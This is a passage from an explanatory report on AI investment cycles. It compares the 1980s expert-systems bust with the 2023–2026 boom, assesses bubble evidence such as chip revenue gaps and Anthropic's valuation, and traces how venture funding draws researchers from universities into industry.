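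Software prices fell even further. Teknowledge's cheaper shell cost $12,000 when it appeared in 1984 and $1,500 two years later, and by 1988 a rival was selling one for $99. Customers who bought a shell still had to supply the knowledge, connect the program to their databases and often hire scarce Lisp programmers, so they finished few of the systems they started. The sellers ended up doing much of this work as consultants, which earned less than selling copies of a program.

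Lisp was not the only reason these companies failed. Teknowledge switched to the widely used language C at the end of 1985 and still lost $10 million on sales of $14 million in 1988. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge lost $6.7 million in one quarter and planned to cut 60 of its 200 jobs.

At about the same time, DARPA's computing office sharply cut funding for expert systems under a new head, appointed in 1987, who thought little of them. It is hard to say how much the cuts contributed to the collapse, because DARPA both paid for research and supported the companies' sales. Falling hardware prices had been hurting the Lisp machine makers for at least a year before the cuts, so the private market would probably have shrunk anyway. The company Inference, which had failed to win much DARPA work and so sold to ordinary businesses, did better than most.

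AAAI's financial accounts show the boom and bust unusually clearly, because companies paid to exhibit at its conferences and sent staff to its tutorials. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the boom brought in substantial income. The 1987 figures come from Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, and the 1992 figures from AAAI (1993).

| AAAI's profit from | 1987 | 1992 | Change |
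|---|---|---|---|
| Conference exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 | −97% |
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 | −85% |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 | −4% |

The membership figure does not show the decline, since AAAI had raised the regular fee from $25 to $40 and was losing members by the early 1990s. Companies were slow to start leaving, but they then left much faster than researchers did. The 1988 conference still drew 5,588 paying visitors and 96 exhibitors, more than a year after Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt. Only 14% of those visitors described themselves as research scientists.

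In the early 1990s most financiers avoided anything called AI. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, helped start an airport gate-scheduling company that grew without venture money. Several surviving expert-systems companies did the opposite of AI washing, playing down the AI they used and describing their products as customer service or business software.

### How investors came back

In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won a photograph-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. The three formed a company with no product, and Google bought it in 2013 after an auction that reached $44 million. In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory with almost no revenue, for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

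These deals gave venture investors a new kind of exit. An AI startup could now repay its backers without ever selling a product, as long as a rich technology company would buy it for its researchers. AI startups worldwide raised about $1.3 billion in 2010 and about $40 billion in 2018.

Self-driving cars attracted some of the largest investments, along with promises of specific launch dates. In 2016 General Motors bought the startup Cruise for a reported $1 billion, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Ford then pledged $1 billion to the startup Argo AI, and wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo closed in October 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, which began inside Google in 2009, was selling over 250,000 driverless rides a week in 2025. The forecasters were right that the technology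 would work but expected it several years too soon, and only companies with very patient owners could wait.

Chatbots had a smaller boom. Babylon, a British company whose chatbot assessed patients' symptoms, claimed in 2018 that its software had beaten the average pass mark in an exam for family doctors. Doctors disputed the comparison. Babylon raised $550 million in 2019, went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion and collapsed in 2023.

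None of this brought on another AI winter. US venture investment in AI fell by 31% in 2022, but investment in all startups fell by 34%, so rising interest rates explain the drop better than disappointment with AI does. Large technology companies also used neural networks in search, advertising and translation, and kept funding research even when startups failed.

### Which causes recur

Brittle products appear in every bust. The translation programs could not cope with ordinary text, expert systems failed on cases their rules did not cover, and self-driving cars struggled with rare situations on the road. Companies were still complaining about reliability in 2026. But making an expert system do something new meant finding an expert and writing more rules, while a frontier lab's customers can often just ask the model. Today's models can do a much wider range of useful work, and people pay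 for them even though they are unreliable.

Developers have also repeatedly promised results by a certain date, from machine translation within three to five years to Ford's self-driving car by 2021. Missing a date does the most harm when funding depends on meeting it, as it can for a public programme or a startup that needs another funding round. Some recent forecasts, such as Aschenbrenner's, have been more accurate than those of the 1980s.

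Cheaper general hardware explains the fall of the Lisp machine makers, but it played no part in the busts that followed the ALPAC and Lighthill reports. In 2012 cheap hardware helped AI, when Hinton's group trained its network on two graphics chips made for video games. The nearest equivalent in 2026 is a cheap or free model that is nearly as good as the best one. It would hurt a lab much as the $99 shell hurt Teknowledge, while making AI more attractive to its users.

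The largest difference between this boom and earlier ones is in sales. The whole AI industry of 1990 took in about $1 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone took in that much in less than a week in the third quarter of 2026. Governments also matter less as customers. No single agency could now end the boom as ALPAC ended work on machine translation, although a government can still seriously damage one company.

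Sales of expert-systems software were on course to double in 1986, but that growth alone would not have reassured a careful investor. Many of the buyers were trying the technology for the first time and did not come back. Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending, whereas the expert-systems companies never had repeat business on anything like that scale.

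## Whether the AI boom of 2023 to 2026 is a bubble

Anthropic's large sales do not by themselves show that investors have paid a sensible price. People arguing about an AI bubble often mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether AI works, whether the money spent on chips and data centres will earn a return, and whether people who buy AI shares at today's prices will profit. Britain's railways worked, but many of the lines built in the 1840s earned little and their shareholders lost money. Amazon eventually became very profitable, but someone who bought its shares at the peak of the internet boom waited about ten years to get their money back.

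### What would count as a bubble

Anyone who calls a bubble before it collapses has to show that prices are too high, which requires a forecast of profits. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) expresses the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is the present value of its future profits and B is the bubble. Because F depends on assumptions, two analysts who agree on every present fact about a frontier lab can still disagree about B if they expect different profit margins in 2035.

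A bubble can last even if everyone knows it exists. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble part of an asset's price will vanish. They will hold the asset only if that part grows by 37.5% in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.10. Steeply rising prices are therefore one sign of a bubble, but good news about profits can also cause them.

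The economist Eugene Fama sets a stricter condition. He would call a price rise a bubble only if it was irrational and somebody could have predicted the fall, and he argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict such falls.

### How often steep rises end in crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Fama's claim on US industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. In 21 of the 40 cases the industry crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

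They then repeated the test on industries in other countries and varied the size of the rise:

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Chance of a crash, US | Chance of a crash, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama was mostly right about average returns. Over the two years after a 100% rise, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% and the 19 that did not gained 46%, so the average return over all 40 was about zero, the same as the market's. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices kept rising for about half a year after the 100% rise, gaining another 30% before they peaked. An investor who bet against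 those industries as soon as they had doubled could have run out of money before the crash.

A rise was more likely to end in a crash if volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, the rise had sped up towards the end, young companies' shares had risen more than older ones', or the whole market had become more expensive relative to earnings. Trading was heavy whether or not a crash followed. In the US data, fast sales growth did not make a crash less likely, which weakens the argument that AI companies' sales justify their share prices.

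Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases overlap. Four of them are parts of the technology sector in the late 1990s, which most people would count as one event. A crash also doesn't prove that the earlier price was irrational, since investors may have learned bad news that nobody could have known earlier.

The test is easier to apply to listed chipmakers than to frontier labs, whose shares had no public price for most of the boom. By mid-November 2026 an index of chip shares had fallen 27% since early October, according to Bloomberg's report in Al Bayan (2026). If October was the peak, the index would have to fall about 18% from its mid-November level to meet the definition of a crash. SpaceX and Anthropic both sold huge amounts of new shares in 2026, which is one of the warning signs.

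### Two attempts to test AI itself

Wang and Chen propose a much broader test than Greenwood and colleagues. They would first sort companies by how much of their revenue or spending really involves AI. For each group, they would estimate what future profits are worth, check whether prices are rising explosively, measure hype in news and company statements, and work out whether spending on infrastructure can pay for itself. A price is rising explosively if it rises faster the higher it already is. Explosive growth in profits would produce the same pattern, so they would also check the gap between prices and their estimate of what future profits are worth.

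They have not yet carried out the test. They describe the data and statistics that a later study should use, and state that they present no new estimates. Their conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is based on other people's evidence up to May 2026. They see the most risk in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects, and the least in the leading chip and cloud companies, which already have large revenues. This division is sensible, but the conclusion that AI is "partly a bubble" is hard to prove wrong. The chip shares that fell 27% in the autumn also belonged to the group they considered best supported.

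Chelikavada and Bennett looked for warning signs in scientific publishing. They started from influential papers on web technology and on AI, collected the papers that cited them and the papers that cited those, and mapped the links between authors for 1994 to 2001 and for 2017 to 2024. The two maps should have changed in similar ways if AI were repeating the internet boom, but groups of internet researchers became smaller and more equal in size, while groups of AI researchers grew larger and more unequal. Only 1,964 of 285,773 AI-era scientists, or 0.7%, had patterns of influence that closely resembled those of the leading internet researchers.

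The researchers also trained a model on stock-market data to recognise three phases of the internet boom (before the bubble, build-up and burst), and then applied it to the AI era. The model gave no coherent answer when it used the main share indexes. When it used a measure of expected market volatility and figures on new listings, it classed 2020 and 2021 as a build-up and 2023 as a burst. That is badly wrong for AI, since the present boom began in 2023. But the model may have detected a real cycle in the wider market for young companies, because new listings boomed while interest rates were near zero and then dried up, and total US venture investment fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023.

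The method had only one bubble to learn from, so it could hardly have done better. Its examples were ten-month stretches of data, and neighbouring stretches shared nine of their ten months, so they held far less independent information than their number suggests. Scientists also publish much more than they did in the 1990s, which changes citation patterns whether or not there is a bubble. The data end in 2024, before investors put in most of the money. Chelikavada and Bennett conclude that there is either no AI bubble or one of a new kind, so their study doesn't settle whether the boom is a bubble.

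### Whether AI works

The first of the three questions is the easiest. Wang and Chen cite experiments in which AI made people more productive. In one, by Noy and Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster and produced better work. In another, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that when it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March.

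Returns for whole companies are harder to find. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers, observed in a May forecast that companies mostly use AI for small improvements in efficiency, and that their technology chiefs therefore struggle to prove its value. Wang and Chen cite a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which returns went mainly to companies that already had good data, skills and management. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI's own research had found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee.

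None of this shows that AI fails to help. Revenue per employee depends on many other things, and a company that uses AI to cut costs may have to pass the savings on to customers because its competitors have done the same. In that case the technology works and society gains, but the company earns no more than before and has less reason to pay its AI supplier a high price.

### Whether the spending pays

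David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, devised the best-known test of whether AI revenue justifies the spending in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) and updated it in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He starts with the annual rate of Nvidia's chip sales and doubles it to cover a data centre's other costs, such as buildings and electricity. He then doubles it again, because a company that sells AI services needs a gross margin of about 50% on the computing it uses. The result is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime.

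The same steps give a much larger figure in 2026. Wang and Chen put Nvidia's data-centre sales at $75.2 billion for the quarter that ended in April, or about $301 billion a year. Doubling that gives $602 billion, and doubling again gives $1.2 trillion.

The chips do not have to earn all of that in 2026. How much they must earn each year depends on how long they last. If chips last six years, sales in 2026 have to cover a sixth of the bill for 2026's chips, a sixth of the bill for 2025's, and so on back to 2021. Nvidia's accounts put its data-centre sales at roughly $11 billion, $15 billion, $48 billion, $115 billion and $194 billion in the five financial years that correspond most closely to 2021 to 2025. With those figures, the calculation gives:

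| Assumed life of a chip | AI revenue needed in 2026 | As a multiple of Anthropic's 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $810 billion | 16 |
| 4 years | $660 billion | 13 |
| 5 years | $540 billion | 11 |
| 6 years | $460 billion | 9 |

The last column assumes that Anthropic takes in $50 billion this year, which it will do if its fourth quarter matches its third. Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole industry, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon report their AI sales together with other business. If all the other sellers together took in three times as much as Anthropic, total AI revenue would be $200 billion, less than half of what even a six-year life requires.

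If chips last longer, most of the revenue needed to cover their cost is still needed, but later. If chip purchases had been level for years, the revenue needed would be $1.2 trillion a year however long chips last. With a six-year life, for example, each year's revenue would have to cover a sixth of the cost of each of six equal purchases. Chip life matters so much today because purchases have grown so fast that the older ones are tiny by comparison.

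Growth could close the gap. If the $200 billion in sales doubled every year while chip purchases stayed at their present rate, sales would overtake the requirement in 2029, whether chips last three years or six. But by then the accumulated shortfall would be about $550 billion if chips last six years and $1.7 trillion if they last three. Somebody would have to finance that shortfall, and investors may refuse before 2029.

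Cahn's method can understate the revenue needed because it leaves out chips from other makers, including those Google designs for itself, and the return that data centre owners expect. It can also overstate that revenue, because some companies use their chips to choose advertisements or improve their own products, and those chips can pay for themselves without any sales of AI services. If AI companies accepted a gross margin of 30% instead of the assumed 50%, the revenue needed would be 29% lower. Computing cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which is close to what Cahn assumed.

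In a similar but longer-range estimate in October, Gartner calculated that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, because most of what customers pay for AI will go to the companies that sell models and applications. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion in spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2030, so on its figures the owners would recover less than half of their outlay by then. The consultancy Bain has found a similar mismatch, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026).

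The $4.9 trillion gap is less alarming than it looks because Gartner's total includes the costs of data centres that open in 2029 or 2030 but leaves out the revenue they will earn after 2030. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive as early as the end of 2032, which would make the investment disappointing but hardly ruinous. The larger danger is that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030, which Gartner considers possible if spending continues at its current pace. Companies can survive such a loss if they have little debt, but may not if they borrowed heavily.

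### Strong demand and weak borrowers

Demand for computing is currently strong. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports that investors took the October earnings of Taiwan Semiconductor, the largest chip manufacturer, as a sign of robust orders. Anthropic has been so short of computing that it signed expensive short-term contracts. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that these contracts were the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Its quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier.

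That operating loss is only about 3% of revenue, and it is a better guide to the business than the net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of the net loss was a noncash charge on notes that convert into shares. Such a charge typically arises because the shares have risen in value.

Anthropic's future spending commitments are a more serious concern. The company disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments are other companies' expected sales, so if Anthropic grew too slowly to pay, its suppliers would be left with data centres they had built for it. Chip orders may also overstate demand. Wang and Chen warn that buyers may order more than they need during a shortage, in which case some of the demand would disappear once supply caught up.

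The suppliers that borrowed most are already under pressure. The software company Oracle has taken on large debts and long leases to build AI data centres. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one level above junk. S&P's analysts admitted that they had "continually underestimated" how much Oracle's AI business would cost, according to The Stack, a technology news site. They also warned that demand could reverse if the leading labs could no longer raise outside money. Oracle's shares fell from more than $300 in September 2025 to $114.

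Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell sharply in October, while the cost of insuring its debt against default surged. Its chief executive told employees that its backlog of orders was more than enough to cover what it owed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave needed no rescue, though Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it.

Higher interest rates make this worse. Bond yields reached their highest level in more than 20 years in 2026, and the US central bank began raising rates again. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus, told CNBC he doubted that CoreWeave's troubles meant the boom was about to end, but said rising rates would call the most speculative projects into question. Data centre lenders also face a risk that railway lenders did not, because the loan may outlast the chips whose rental income is meant to repay it.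 If rents fall when newer chips arrive, the borrower still owes the same amount.

Hong notes that Gartner expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to cope better than the specialists. The three companies earn large profits from other businesses, but their spending on AI could still be unprofitable.

### Whether today's shareholders profit

Anthropic's listing put a public price on a frontier lab. On November 19 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above that price on December 4, according to reports in Fortune. At the December 4 price, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times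 its annualized third-quarter revenue. Small changes in beliefs about long-run growth could justify swings that large, but nothing that happened to the business in those two weeks could.

The price implies a forecast of Anthropic's revenue. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year for ten years, and the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares. It must then be worth about $5.7 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, as they might for a large and successful company, Anthropic must earn about $230 billion a year. With a net profit margin of 25%, that requires annual revenue of about $910 billion, 13 times the present rate. Revenue would have to grow by 30% a year for a decade.

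Very few companies have grown 30% a year for ten years from a starting point of $68 billion, though that rate may sound modest after Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year. If competition held its profit margin to 10%, Anthropic would need revenue of about $2.3 trillion and growth of 42% a year to satisfy the same shareholders. People who bought Anthropic's shares in December 2026 could do badly even if AI transformed the economy and the data centres paid for themselves, because Anthropic's customers could keep most of the benefit.

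OpenAI's investors rely on similar assumptions but have less public information. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and that it might file in the second half of 2026. In December 2026 Fortune reported that its revenue growth rate was stagnating. If the growth rate holds steady, revenue still rises, but a price that assumes accelerating growth would have to fall.

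People who invested early in either company could still profit after a steep fall in its share price. Anthropic shares bought at the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, for example, would still be profitable if they lost three-quarters of their December 2026 price. A crash would therefore hurt recent buyers most, including members of the public who could not invest before the listing.

### What investors believe

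In November 2026, Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers questioned 169 people, who together managed $461 billion. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points. The question covered companies in general, but Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, read the answers as a call for a pause in AI spending. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that 52% expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

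The managers had also started to act on their doubts. The net percentage holding more technology shares than their benchmarks fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. When the bank asked about the biggest tail risk to markets, the most common answer was an AI bubble, at 34%, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% named the bonds of the big AI spenders and 30% named private lending, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

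More managers were still overweight in technology than underweight, and they held only 3.6% of their assets in cash, so most had not prepared for a crash. Just 3% expected a recession. Hartnett concluded that the euphoria was over but investors were not yet frightened enough to make shares a bargain.

Prominent investors disagree about what such doubts mean. Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, thinks AI is almost certainly in a bubble. Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, thinks it is not in one yet, because investors are still wary, and in a true mania hardly anyone worries about the price. The November survey supports his claim that investors are wary, but wariness does little to prevent a bubble. Robert Shiller drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they crashed. Wary investors also have little effect on the price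 of a private company, since they can usually only decline to buy.

Other investors consider the spending justified. Goldman Sachs's analysts expect the main index of large US companies to rise 17% over the next year, and Morgan Stanley's think AI spending could make 2027 a good year to take risks. Greenhaus notes that sceptics have repeatedly announced the end of the boom since 2022, and that share prices rose to new highs each time. Ma's list of false alarms includes each new trillion in Nvidia's market value, the cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek, and Sam Altman's admission that there was a bubble. The warnings were wrong about the date, but that is little evidence of whether prices are too high. In the cases that Greenwood and colleagues studied, a warning could seem wrong for months before the crash came.

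These positions conflict less than they appear. Greenhaus's case rests on strong earnings and demand, which could continue for another year or two even if Griffin is right about prices. Marks judges investors' mood, which can change within weeks. None of them needs to deny that AI works. The evidence for overbuilding is strongest where companies have borrowed to buy chips that may wear out or become obsolete before the revenue arrives. Lenders to Oracle and CoreWeave already doubt that they will be fully repaid. The evidence on Anthropic is more evenly balanced, because nobody can yet tell whether it will keep a 25% margin or a 10% one.

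## How venture money moves researchers and their topics

The boom has already changed where AI researchers work. A startup that has raised a billion dollars can pay far more than a university, offer shares that might multiply in value, and buy more computing power than most professors will ever use. There is good evidence that researchers have left universities for companies, but it is harder to show that money also changes which ideas they study, because many would have turned to a successful method anyway.

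### Pay, shares and computing power

Companies were paying star AI researchers very well long before ChatGPT. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid its co-founder Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 (Gofman and Jin, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*). In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that the company made such offers only for a few senior roles.

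Few startups can match such sums in cash, so they offer shares. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues that June. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion by the following April. A researcher who joined with 0.1% of the company would have seen that stake grow from $5 million to $32 million on paper, or less if SSI issued new shares. If staff shares in SSI were overvalued by 56%, the average Gornall and Strebulaev found for common shares, the stake would be worth at most about $20 million, and the researcher might have no way to sell it.

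Some researchers care more about computing power than pay. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 graphics chips, while Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's best by the end of the year. Startups can now get computing on a similar scale. Nvidia has bought shares in Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and agreed to supply it with chips that will draw at least a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

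*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that institutions that take part in the leading AI conferences now tend to be those with specialised hardware and large amounts of computing power. Rich universities also attract stronger researchers, so hardware probably explains only part of the pattern.

### Whether job seekers care who the investors are

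A famous investor might help a startup recruit before the startup has spent any of the money. Comparing startups with and without famous investors would prove little, because good startups attract both good investors and good applicants. Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on AngelList Talent, a website for startup jobs.

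From February to April 2020, AngelList added two kinds of badge to its search results. One marked startups with a top investor and named a famous company that the same investor had backed, for example "Same Investor as Amazon". The other marked startups that had raised money in the past six months. The badges were always true, and AngelList showed each kind to a random half of its users, so the researchers could compare how people responded to the same startup with and without the badge.

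The sample had 8,187 users, who made 15,221 searches. The top-investor badge had these effects:

| What the user did | Increase with the badge |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the listing in any way | 30% |
| Clicked for more information | 26% |
| Began an application | 35% |
| Sent an application | 67% |

Users clicked on only about 1.6% of the listings, so a 30% increase means roughly five more clicks per thousand listings shown. The effect was larger for young startups, which applicants know least about, and for users in San Francisco, New York and Boston. Stronger candidates responded as much as weaker ones.

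The badge for recent funding had no detectable effect, which suggests that applicants care more about who invested in a company than about whether it raised money recently. But that badge appeared on only about 2% of listings, compared with 7% for the investor badge, so the experiment could more easily have missed a small effect.

Some users may have been responding to the word "Amazon". In a separate survey, 92% of respondents understood that the startup's only link to Amazon was a shared investor, but people can understand this and still be impressed by the name. Bernstein and colleagues also could not see who was hired. The users were mostly ordinary job seekers, with developers the largest group, followed by people in marketing. A leading AI researcher, by contrast, has many other ways to judge a lab and probably knows some of the people in it.

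The 30% figure also doesn't show whether the badge made people more interested in startups in general or only shifted their interest from one startup to another. If it only shifted interest, well-known investors help their own companies recruit without drawing anyone out of a university.

### What the new labs are betting on

SSI raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, tying the data company Databricks at the top of Crunchbase's list, according to International Business Times. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives the same figure for Nvidia's investment alone. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had backed SSI earlier, but this round seems to have come mostly or entirely from Nvidia, a chip supplier.

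Sutskever is betting that a different approach will overtake today's language models. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, a Chinese account of the deal, reports Sutskever's view that making these models larger brings diminishing gains. He thinks their basic weakness is that they generalise poorly, doing very well on one task but failing when the setting changes. He would prefer a system that learns more as a brain does, with its own internal feedback. Language models' progress in 2026 counts against the claim that they have little room left to improve, though another method could still prove better.

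Outsiders cannot judge how SSI's work is going. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that SSI has raised more than $7 billion without releasing any notable models or research papers. Nvidia says it invested after "obtaining rare access" to the research. That is a better basis for investing than reputation alone, but Nvidia also gains a customer. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and Nvidia's will now give it about ten times as much computing power.

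Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's most senior engineers, founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three other former Google AI leaders, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The founders want AI agents to run experiments, learn from the results and improve the system that runs the next ones. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that the company has already run more than 5,000 of these automated loops.

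Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, about 280 times the median AI seed round in early 2026 and $28 million for each of its 43 staff. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined them, so it now owns part of a company that four of its best-known researchers left to start. More than 200 individuals also invested, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Jennifer Doudna.

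Dean writes that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch. That was more than three months before he announced the round, so most of them were probably responding to the founders' names. The founders held more than 400 in-person interviews. Dean claims that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, but he does not say what measures he used, and the same post invites readers to apply for jobs.

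Both labs raised money on their founders' records before they had products to sell. Venture funds make most of their returns from a few investments, so this is a fairly ordinary gamble for them. It also gives a few dozen famous researchers far more say over what gets tried than equally able people unknown to investors.

### When a large company hires the staff

A well-funded lab can lose its researchers as quickly as it hired them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 people at Inflection, a chatbot startup, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. It continued under new managers, with a different business.

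In such a deal the buyer hires the people and licenses the technology without buying the company. This can be faster than an ordinary takeover and may avoid a long review by competition authorities, though Britain's regulator decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. The licence fee gives investors an exit. The prospect of such a deal also makes joining a startup less risky for researchers, because a large company may want them even if the product fails.

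Staff whom the buyer does not hire can do much worse than those it does. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. About 250 employees stayed at the company without its leaders. A few days later another startup, Cognition, bought what was left and gave these employees a share of the proceeds, but Google's deal had not guaranteed this.

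Large companies also hire founders one at a time. SSI's first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. Several co-founders of Thinking Machines went to Meta or OpenAI within a year of its launch. A lab that pays mainly in shares can keep researchers only while they believe the shares will be worth more than a rival's offer, so a fall in its valuation could lead them to leave even if the lab has plenty of cash.

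### What universities lose

Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities, wholly or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded AI startups. Much of the industry hiring was by companies such as Google and Facebook, which paid from their profits, so venture capital directly financed fewer than a third of the departures.

They then looked at 504 graduates of 84 universities who founded AI startups after finishing their degrees between 2010 and 2018. When more tenured professors had left a university four to six years before a class graduated, fewer members of that class founded AI startups, and those who did raised less. An increase in departures of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between universities, went with nearly 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less per startup.

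Gofman and Jin think the students missed out on knowledge they would have gained from the professors who left. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, which fits this explanation because those students had already had time to learn from the professors. The effect was also strongest when the departing professors were experts in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and among students with master's degrees or doctorates.

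They tested several other explanations. The affected universities still attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious fellowships, so the best students did not seem to be going elsewhere. Local economic trouble is unlikely to be the cause, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. A decline across the whole university would have hurt other kinds of information technology startup too, but those did not suffer. Recent departures did not have the largest effect, as they would have if departing professors had hired their best students before those students could start companies.

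The loss of founders is small in absolute terms. Each university in the sample produced an average of two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop means one fewer founder per university in about 30 years. The fall in funding matters more, and neither figure includes the companies that the departing professors started. Professors raised about twice as much early funding as founders with only a bachelor's degree, so the economy may have gained startups overall even though students lost teachers.

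Universities often try to keep a professor by allowing part-time work in industry. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes a follow-up by the same researchers, which found that this arrangement had worse results than a complete departure. The professor may be distracted, and the university may find it harder to hire a replacement while the professor still holds the post.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used the affiliations printed on papers to follow 60,701 AI researchers between 2000 and 2020. About 89% spent their whole observed careers outside industry, 3% were always in industry, and 8% moved from universities to companies. Fewer moved from companies to universities.

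Researchers who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move to a company in a given year than otherwise similar researchers. That figure falls to 19% after adjusting for how often they were cited and how well connected they were, which suggests that companies mostly wanted influential researchers, many of whom worked on deep learning. Companies also tended to hire people early in their careers and from famous universities. A quarter of researchers who left a top-five institution for another job went to a company.

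Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed. After moving, researchers rose about eight percentile points in the yearly citation ranking relative to their matches. This advantage then shrank by about 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after roughly eleven years. The early gain may come from better equipment and well-known colleagues. The decline could mean that the researchers became less productive, but they may equally have turned to work that their employers kept secret.

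The shift to industry is clearest among new PhDs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. Stanford's AI Index put the share at 71% in 2022, with 20% going to universities. These percentages can exaggerate the loss to universities. If universities hire 40 of 100 graduates in one year and 40 of 200 some years later, their share halves even though they hired the same number. Most graduates in many other technical subjects also go to companies.

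### How to measure the range of AI research

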